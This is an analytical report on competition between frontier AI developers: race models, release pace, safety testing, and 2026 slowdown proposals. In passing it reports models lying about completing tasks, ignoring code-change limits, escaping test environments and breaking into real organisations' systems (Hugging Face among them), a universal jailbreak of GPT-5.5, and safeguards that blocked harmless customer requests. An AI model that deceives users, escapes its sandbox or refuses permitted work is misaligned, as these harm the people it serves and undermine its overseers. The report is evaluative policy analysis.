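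The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams and hostility | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous. The one exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Extra teams can then lower the risk, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

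Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous, as the case of two fully informed teams shows. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. To overtake it, the follower must set its own safety Δ lower, so overtaking is worth s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the share of a win's value that a team loses when its rival wins instead. The leader can raise its safety only until these two values are equal, at s = Δ/e. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead can maintain a safety level of 0.6, but one that is 0.1 ahead can maintain only 0.1. In this model, a leading developer therefore becomes less careful as its nearest rival gets closer.

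### When rivals hold back

Armstrong and colleagues assume that someone will build the AI and that the teams choose their safety only once. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, objected that a dangerous technology may not be worth racing for, even selfishly. In one of her games, each of two players can build or pass. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is some chance that both players lose ten units in a catastrophe. If that chance is 50%, a player can expect these payoffs:

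| | Rival builds | Rival passes |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −6 | −1 |
| Player passes | −10 | 0 |

With Grace's payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of catastrophe is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. Between the two, the best choice is to do whatever the rival does, so the decision depends on what the player expects the rival to do. At 50%, for example, a player should build if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the rival will. Grace made up the numbers, so they do not show which of these situations AI companies are in.

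*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern for two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and a company that gets ahead of it exposes both to a disaster that would end their profits. Each company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, so there is no single winner. Both companies race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high, and either outcome can last when the risk is in between.

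Suppose two companies' profits would each grow 20% a year if both raced, but safety research can keep up with only half that speed. Slowing down to match it would cut each company's profit growth to 10% a year. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster above 10% a year, both companies do better by slowing down. They may still race, because neither wants to be the only one that slows.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, since a company can build up a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues, in contrast, found that knowing more about capabilities increases the danger, but the teams in their model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only push them to take more risks. Companies that compete repeatedly can use the same information to check that a rival is holding back. AI developers release models every few weeks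 and keep their best ones private, so a model of repeated competition fits them better.

People in an experiment also tended to copy their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and paid more, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, people did not play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

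In further analysis of 338 players' choices, players had 80% to 90% higher odds of making an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one. Players who were behind also took more risks, but this was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The researchers had not planned these tests, and the players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment is weak evidence about companies.

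In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much a race speeds up AI development. In his example, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses top human experts. They would take 69 months if they all followed a common research rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff. The companies hurry partly because each counts only its own share of the added danger, but Gan attributes most of the haste to the contest for commercial leadership.

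That attribution depends on Gan's assumptions. He assumed that racing companies put half of their computing power into research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. His model can be used to estimate the losses from such a race, but not to show that companies are in one. He describes the numbers as illustrative.

### Why close competitors innovate faster

Economists have studied races to innovate since long before AI, though usually races without any risk of disaster. In 1962, Kenneth Arrow described a reason for a dominant company to wait. Suppose a monopolist earns $60 million a year from its product and would earn $100 million from a better one. It gains only $40 million by innovating, because the new product replaces the old one's profits. A newcomer who took over the market would gain the full $100 million. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition,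 Creative Destruction and Innovation*, explain how later work complicated this result.

The monopolist's calculation changes if a newcomer is about to develop the better product. Suppose the two would then share the market and earn $35 million each. If the monopolist develops it first, it earns $100 million instead of $35 million, a gain of $65 million, while the newcomer would gain only $35 million by being first. A leading AI developer therefore has a reason to delay replacing a profitable model until a rival is close to developing a better one, and then a strong reason to hurry.

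*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which only the first company to finish wins, and a company that invests more is likely to finish sooner. Each extra competitor lowers everyone's chance of winning, so each company invests less. The innovation still arrives earlier, because more companies are trying. For example, if two companies each succeed at a rate of 0.5 per year, the first success takes a year on average. With four companies at a rate of 0.4 each, it takes an average of seven and a half months.

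Competition can also discourage innovation. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) studied 311 companies listed in London between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. The pattern remained when they used privatisations, competition rulings and the European single market to isolate changes in competition that innovation had not caused.

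One explanation for the pattern is the distance between competitors. Evenly matched companies earn little, so they gain a lot by pulling ahead. A company far behind has less reason to try, because strong competition would leave it with little profit even if it caught up.

The leading AI developers look like the neck-and-neck companies, since only about three weeks separated the best two in June 2026. Followers have also kept trying to catch up, probably because published methods and distillation make it cheap. So the theory predicts rapid innovation in AI. The British evidence supports that prediction but not the one about safety, because patents measure how much companies invent, not how carefully they test.

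### Does a shorter lead make waiting more expensive?

GPT-4's lead lasted about 50 weeks, and the typical lead since then has lasted about seven. Four weeks of extra testing would have used up about 8% of GPT-4's lead, but about 57% of a typical lead since.

The percentages exaggerate the change. Suppose a developer earns an extra $20 million for every week it leads, and its rival's launch date is fixed. Four weeks of testing then costs $80 million whether the lead is 52 weeks or seven. The longer lead is worth $1.04 billion in total and the shorter one $140 million, so a developer that misses the shorter lead loses much less. It can also expect another chance soon. Griffith and Van Reenen trace the general point to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that companies have less reason to innovate if competition quickly removes the profits.

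A short lead is therefore a strong reason to hurry only if some of its benefits outlast it. For example, customers may stay after the lead ends. Suppose each week in the lead wins customers who bring in $1 million a week. Giving up four of those weeks for testing costs the developer $28 million if each customer stays for seven weeks, and $416 million if each stays for two years.

A better model can also speed up the developer's own research. If it makes research 1.5 times as fast, going four weeks without it loses two weeks of work at the old pace, or about nine days at the new one. The developer loses this time only if it delays its own use of the model, so testing before a public release doesn't slow research if staff are already using the model. The speedup is therefore a better reason to train the next model early than to release it early.

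The chance of winning a permanent lead can seem worth more to a developer than all of these amounts. Suppose its managers see a 1% chance that the current race will give the winner a permanent advantage worth $5 trillion, and think four weeks of testing would lower their chance of winning by two percentage points. The testing would then cost them an expected $1 billion. But managers who believe AI could become that powerful also have more reason to fear a disaster, and so to slow down.

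### Does caution always slow a developer down?

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, every precaution lowers a team's chance of winning. Some real precautions do too, such as the cautious safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which blocked harmless requests from paying customers. But other safety work improves the product, since few customers want an agent that cheats or goes beyond its permissions. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and, in OpenAI's test, better at staying within its permissions.

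A company that rushes can also lose the lead it was trying to gain. Anthropic, for example, had to do without its best public model while Fable 5 was off the market. A company may also have to pay damages, or lose customers who no longer trust it. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which developers that skip precautions move faster but bear the resulting risk themselves. Liability and reputation make the real race more like this one.

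These pressures work best when customers notice a failure and know who caused it. A company whose coding agent deletes a customer's files will probably hear about it the same day. But customers cannot see a small increase in the chance of a catastrophe, and most of the victims would not be customers. The threat of damages also cannot fully deter a company from causing harm that would cost more than the company is worth.

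Where market and legal pressures are too weak, companies may have to cooperate. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that help: companies trust one another, gain a lot if everyone is careful, lose a lot if nobody is, lose little by being careful when others are careless, and gain little by being careless when others are careful. The paper argues that companies sometimes misjudge these conditions and think their interests conflict more than they do, in which case better information alone could help.

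A company could follow its own testing rules exactly and still add to the danger by moving fast. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that researchers use each generation of AI to study how to make AI safe. If a new generation arrives every six months instead of every year, they have half as long to learn from each one.

### Is there really a race?

The market for AI does not have a single winner. Sales have become less concentrated, and Anthropic's revenue grew faster than OpenAI's during a period when OpenAI usually had the best model. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model better than that of Armstrong and colleagues. The leader could still pull away permanently if AI becomes good enough at AI research.

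Companies can also race when racing isn't in their interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), cities hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A city learns nothing about what is inside its own horse by watching others hurry.

Talk of a race could create one when each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. In Grace's game with a 50% chance of catastrophe, a player who thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival will build should hold back. If alarming speeches raise that estimate to 30%, the player should build. When the danger is low, such talk makes no difference, because both players would build anyway.

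Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that American companies have often talked about a race with China. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most mental work.) One official concluded that Altman was making a sales pitch. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests before release warned that the bill would help China take the lead.

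Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, calls the idea of a race between the United States and China for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. He and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that China's government was concentrating on using AI throughout the economy and showed no sign of a vast state project to build AGI. They think the real race is between American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race between countries would encourage secrecy and make it harder to cooperate on safety research.

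Their case is strongest for government policy. Transformer reports that the heads of several Chinese companies do want to build AGI, although their companies invest far less than American ones, and China's best public models are only months behind. Talk of a race also can't explain all the competition between American companies, which have customers to win. Such talk may have mattered more by weakening support for rules that would have slowed every company equally.

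### Behaviour that would tell the explanations apart

Fast releases fit nearly all of these theories. Other decisions would help to distinguish them:

| If developers are mainly responding to | They should |
|---|---|
| A close rival | Cut testing when the rival catches up, and test for longer when the gap widens |
| A shared fear of disaster | Pause when they are ahead, and hurry only when they are behind |
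| Profits from their existing models | Hold back finished models when no rival is near |
| Customers who stay | Hurry most in markets where customers rarely switch |
| Faster research | Hurry to use new models internally, but not necessarily to release them |
| Hope of a decisive final lead | Move chips from paying customers to research |
| Demand for reliable products | Test longest for the failures that customers notice |
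| Talk of a race | Speed up after alarming claims about a rival whose models have not changed |

Each kind of behaviour can have another cause. A leader may pause because it lacks chips, and testing may take less time because software now does more of it. The most useful evidence would be a developer's test plans from before and after a rival's surprise launch. If the developer dropped planned tests that it still had time to run, fear of the rival would be the most likely explanation.

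## How has the pace changed when and how models are released?

Leading developers now release models every few weeks, and each release is usually a small step. Epoch AI's data list seven numbered models from OpenAI in the 11 months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, an average of 56 days apart:

| Model | Release | Days since the last | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 | 149.6 |
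| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 | 153.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 | 156.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | 158.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 | 161.1 |

The six releases after GPT-5 added 11 points in total, or just under two each on average. Earlier releases were further apart, with 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and more than nine between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

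Version numbers exaggerate the speedup, because OpenAI decides which models get one. Its reasoning models had separate names until GPT-5, which OpenAI described as the successor to both the reasoning model o3 and GPT-4o. Counting reasoning models but not small versions or updates, OpenAI released a model on average about every six months between GPT-4 and o1-preview, every nine weeks between o1-preview and GPT-5, and every eight weeks after that. Most of the speedup therefore came in late 2024, along with reasoning models. Rivalry may have contributed, but so did the technology, since a developer can apply more reinforcement learning to an existing base model without repeating its pretraining.

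Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day, 5 February 2026, but this is weak evidence that either company timed its launch to answer the other. Anthropic released nine models between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.6. If both companies had picked working days at random in that period, the chance of at least one shared launch date would still have been about one in five.

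### From months of testing to days

Testers reportedly had up to six months with GPT-4 before its release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave testers days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that they sometimes had less than a week. This could matter because, according to Windows Central, testers didn't discover some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities until two months into their work.

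The three articles rely on the same newspaper report and its unnamed sources, so they are not independent evidence. OpenAI did not deny that tests had become faster, but said automation had made them more efficient. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former employee criticised OpenAI for testing "checkpoints", versions saved before a model is finished. OpenAI replied that these were nearly identical to the final models, The Decoder reported.

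Automated testing works well for known dangers because a program can put thousands of prepared questions to a model overnight, but it finds only what its designers thought to look for. The testers who needed two months with GPT-4 were discovering dangers that nobody had listed.

Small steps between models are another reason to test each one for less time, since a model two points better than the last is unlikely to have many new abilities. But the steps add up. GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 points above GPT-5, more than half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A developer that compares each model only with its predecessor could approve every one without noticing the total improvement.

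The launch of GPT-4o in 2024 is the best evidence that deadlines, and not just better tools, shortened safety tests. OpenAI reportedly invited people to the launch party before its safety team had run the tests. Better tools cannot explain why the company chose a date before it knew the results. But the account comes from one unnamed source, and OpenAI could still have cancelled the launch.

Faster progress also widens the gap that long testing creates between a developer's best model and the one it sells. A developer could test every model for six months and still release one every eight weeks, with three or four in testing at a time. But at 14 points a year, its customers would always get a model seven points below its best, which is about how far open-weight models trail the leaders. At the 2023 rate, six months of testing would have meant a gap of three points. If only one company tested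 for that long, it would be selling something its customers could soon get almost free.

By 2026 outside testing had become normal among the major developers, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that nothing forces developers to act on the results. For example, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model lied about completing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Apollo did not think this substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI released the model and published the result in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Outside testers can inform customers through such results but cannot delay a launch.

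### Late and missing system cards

A system card is useful mainly while customers and governments are deciding how to treat a new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one, apparently breaking promises to the American government and at international summits (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Weeks later, Google published a card that an AI governance expert called meagre. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest ECI score for only 16 days, so even a short delay can last longer than a model's time as the most capable one available.

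OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. The model's ECI score supports that description, at 137.5 compared with 144.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google could not give the same reason for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card.

Google also said it would publish a fuller report once per model family, according to Fortune. This saves work when a company releases several versions a year, but a version adapted for programming or security may behave very differently from the original model. Experts also criticised Meta's model card for Llama 4 as too thin.

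Pace probably explains these gaps better than secrecy does, because Google did eventually publish. The delay had few legal consequences because the promises were voluntary and neither the United States nor Britain had a binding rule at the time. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy the law and keeps another that it takes more seriously.

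### Two decisions in spring 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had a model that could carry out much of a cyberattack by itself. Anthropic restricted who could use its model, while OpenAI sold access widely and restricted what most customers could do with it.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 7 April | 23 April |
| First users | About 50 partner organisations | Customers in general |
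| Simulated 32-step attack on a company | Succeeded in 3 of 10 runs | Succeeded in 2 of 10 runs |
| Model of this class on general release | 9 June, as Claude Fable 5 | 23 April |

The British government's AI Security Institute ran the simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours. No model before Mythos had completed it. The two models had only ten runs each, so the difference between them could easily be chance.

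Anthropic said it held Mythos back because the model could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without help. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to do so. The company wanted its partners to fix their software first, and released a Mythos-class model to everyone once it had stronger safeguards against hacking.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He was defending Anthropic against a critic five days before its prospectus became public, so he had reasons to stress the loss. Epoch AI's scores make it possible to check his claim.

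1. When Anthropic announced Mythos, the best public model was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 158.6.
2. Epoch AI has no score for Mythos Preview, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June. If the April model was already that good, releasing it would have put Anthropic 3.9 points ahead, or more than three months at 14 points a year.
3. By the time Fable 5 came out, GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 161.7. The lead was down to 0.8 points, or about three weeks.

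The preview may have been weaker than Fable 5, so three months is probably near the upper limit. Even so, the estimate fits what Amodei wrote.

The delay gave defenders less time than Anthropic had hoped. Anthropic had expected another company to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GPT-5.5 came out after 16 days. Attackers still had to get past OpenAI's safeguards, so the real length of the head start depended on how well those safeguards worked. Despite the restrictions on access to Mythos, an unauthorised group got into it on the day Anthropic announced it, according to the newsletter Tech Trenches.

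Some observers doubted that danger was the main reason for the restriction. Sam Altman called the approach "fear-based marketing". Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether talk of danger was a cover for a shortage of computing power. There is some evidence of a shortage. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) noted that Anthropic had just stopped customers from using their subscriptions with other companies' agent software, and that its website had been available 98.73% of the time over 90 days, or down for about 27 hours.

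Scarce chips may well have made the decision easier, but they do not fully explain it. A company that only wanted to limit demand could have charged a very high price, and Fable 5's overcautious safeguards make sense only if Anthropic was worried about misuse or being blamed for it.

OpenAI relied on several layers of protection for GPT-5.5. The model refuses clearly harmful requests. A fast program picks out conversations about computer security, and a second model checks them and blocks dangerous answers. OpenAI can also suspend accounts, and it gives security professionals fuller access after verifying their identity. It argued that these safeguards let many more defenders use the model without OpenAI deciding centrally who deserved to defend themselves.

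The AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which got harmful answers to every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a fault in the version it sent to the institute prevented the testers from checking whether the changes worked. OpenAI's own testing campaigns found that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

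The release timing gained OpenAI sales and, with GPT-5.5 Pro, the top ECI score for 47 days. If the repair had failed, the release could have given attackers a powerful tool. The missing check seems small compared with that risk, since the original attack took less than a working day to develop. This suggests the launch date mattered a great deal to OpenAI, though the company may simply have trusted its own tests.

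OpenAI had also built up its safeguards against hacking over its three previous releases, so by April it had a system to extend. Mythos was a larger jump, and Anthropic had to strengthen its protections before selling it. Frequent small releases can give a developer practice in controlling its models, even if they leave less time to test each one.

The decisions also fit the theory that a developer is more careful when it is ahead. Anthropic waited while it had a clear lead, and OpenAI, which was catching up, released its model. Anthropic's general release came after the gap had closed, but also after its safeguards had improved, so we can't tell from this one case which change ended the wait.

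### Why followers give models away

A company whose model is well behind the best one cannot charge much for access, so it gives up little revenue by publishing the weights. In return it gets users, improvements from outside researchers and some power to push down its rivals' prices. As the company catches up, publishing the weights means giving up more revenue.

Meta's history fits this pattern. In April 2025 it published the weights of Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 133.0, almost 12 points (about ten months of progress) behind the leader. A year later it launched Muse Spark, a closed model that scored 152.6, six points (about five months) behind. Muse Spark was the first frontier model under Meta's new AI chief, Alexandr Wang, so the change of management may have influenced the decision to keep it closed as much as the smaller gap did.

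OpenAI has also given away capability that was no longer new. On 5 August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.7, and two days later it released the closed GPT-5, which scored 150. DeepSeek-R1 was almost as capable as gpt-oss-120b and had been freely available since January, so OpenAI gave away little that customers couldn't already get for free.

Distance from the leader only partly explains which developers publish their weights. Chinese developers mostly kept publishing theirs in 2026, although the best of them were about as close to the front as Meta. They have far fewer chips, and open weights let customers run the models on their own hardware. They may also exaggerate how close they are. DeepSeek said that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders, but V4 Pro's score of 149.2 in April 2026 was slightly below what GPT-5 had reached more than eight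 months earlier.

Security is becoming a stronger reason to keep weights private. Most of GPT-5.5's protections run on OpenAI's servers, so they would not cover a copy on an attacker's own computer. It is unclear whether this concern influenced Meta, but the same concern would apply to any open model with similar hacking capabilities.

### Cheaper versions of last season's best

GPT-5.6 came in three versions. Sol set a new high score for OpenAI's standard models. Terra scored 158.9, about the same as GPT-5.5 had 11 weeks earlier, and Luna scored 156.2, about the same as GPT-5.4 had four months earlier.

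Cost explains this best. A smaller model needs less computing power for each answer, which matters when chips are scarce. A developer that sells a cheap version before open-weight models catch up can also keep customers who would otherwise leave.

More versions also mean more to test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 focused on two models and put the results for the others in an appendix. Small and fast models can now need serious safeguards of their own. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card* says the model was the first in the fast Instant series that the company treated as highly capable in both hacking and biology. Despite the shared name, it scored 15 points below GPT-5.5 on the ECI.

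### Using a model before selling it

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it and 15 weeks before Fable 5 went on sale. Anthropic lost sales during the delay but could still use the model for research. Being able to use a model internally means a developer loses less by holding it back, which encourages caution.

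Keeping a model private has other advantages. Rivals cannot train on its answers, and the developer can use scarce chips for its own research and find faults before customers do. OpenAI's staff used an unfinished GPT-5.5, and the company then studied how the model behaved in recorded programming sessions. It estimated that GPT-5.5 was slightly more likely than GPT-5.4 to go against what users wanted, for example by ignoring limits on which code it could change. Almost all of these problems were minor. The more serious ones occurred in 0.01% of samples for both models, though that rate would still produce about 100 in a million similar sessions.

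Models also pose risks before they are released. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before letting staff use Mythos widely, in case it damaged the company's own systems, which it had never done for an earlier model. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reported in September 2026 that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had escaped from test environments and broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic alone had found four such cases. None of the break-ins caused significant damage, but delaying the public launch would not have prevented them.

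In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives another reason to stay at the front without selling everything at once. He argues that a leading company can pull the others towards safer practices, although he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. By then Anthropic was holding back some newer models until it had better tools for detecting misuse. Tech Trenches pointed out that the products Anthropic needed to sell that quarter still arrived on schedule, including Fable 5.2, which came out ten days before the company's shares began trading.

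## Can developers bind themselves, or one another, to go slower?

By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had all supported a call to slow AI development. By then OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic later postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks. Each company chose the length of its own delay. So far neither delay has visibly affected how often companies release models or how fast test scores rise.

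### Safety promises that depend on rivals

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. The developer tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that crosses a threshold, but it can change the policy itself.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would announce any adjustment. The clause means OpenAI doesn't have to keep strict safeguards when its rivals don't, but it also means that one careless rival could lead OpenAI to lower its own standard. In August 2026 OpenAI had seven close rivals on the ECI. If each had an independent 10% chance per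 year of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be 52%.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a promise to halt development if the company's models outpaced its safety procedures. Shapero (2026) reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* that Anthropic removed it in February 2026. Anthropic had hoped that the industry would come to agree about the risks, but the industry had not. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A report summarised by Fudan University also argues that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind without making the world much safer. It proposes that leading laboratories in several countries stop together, with some way of checking that they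 have.

This is a good argument against a long halt by one company and a weaker one against a short delay. At 14 ECI points a year, a year-long halt would set a company back by several times the usual gap between the top companies, while a six-week delay would set it back by at most 1.6 points. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview less than two months after it dropped the promise, although its policy did not require that. Companies can be more or less cautious than their frameworks require, so a framework's wording is an unreliable guide to what a company will do.

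### From a staff statement to a postponed training run

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They did not ask for a pause, but they asked the American government to back an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research in case that became necessary. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his counterpart at Meta, Shengjia Zhao.

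According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories agreed that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, but they agreed on little else. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

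The same month, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI also concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its framework. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it strengthened its research systems against escapes. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer.

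Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued during the pause. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. A reader in the forum discussion *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* pointed out that the company had paused only some of its training.

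OpenAI's new monitoring may cost more in the long run than the two-week pause did. The company estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the models it watches. This expense lasts as long as the monitoring does and grows with the number of agents.

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident had shown that developers could lose control of groups of agents. He thought that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Now, he argued, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Pacing, as he uses the word, means taking enough time to make each model safe without stopping development. He proposed three steps:

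1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check that the other complies.

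Amodei also feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he never explains how he arrived at this forecast. A later date would make the case for more caution somewhat less urgent without undermining it.

His rivals answered the same day. Altman agreed and said OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk, who rents data centre capacity to Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the three as endorsing "variations" of the proposal, which is a weaker commitment than accepting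 its terms.

Politicians were less welcoming. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, had already complained in August that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

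In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reported that the announcement came a day before the company's annual developer conference. A company that cared only about publicity and sales would have had good reason to launch the model there, so the cancellation is some of the better evidence that safety standards can delay a product.

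Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models, Freedom Bunker reported. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that handle reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, and that more than 100 others were to follow.

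Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* pointed out that Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The same goes for Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to develop its successors.

### A shared limit on pretraining

A joint slowdown needs a measure that all developers accept. On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. He published OpenAI's own figures, although they show competitors where the company stands. For a text of N tokens, the logarithm of perplexity is:

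log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability the model gave to each correct token)

Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts tokens, with lower values meaning better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach about 0.68 to 0.70, and he expects current ways of checking their behaviour to work less well by then. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until they reach a specified safety milestone. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

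Companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes a common limit harder to define. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a total log-probability of −90. If one divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 150, their log-perplexities are 0.75 and 0.60. A lower limit of 0.70 would stop only the second model. Measuring predictions per character would remove this difference, as long as both models read the same text.

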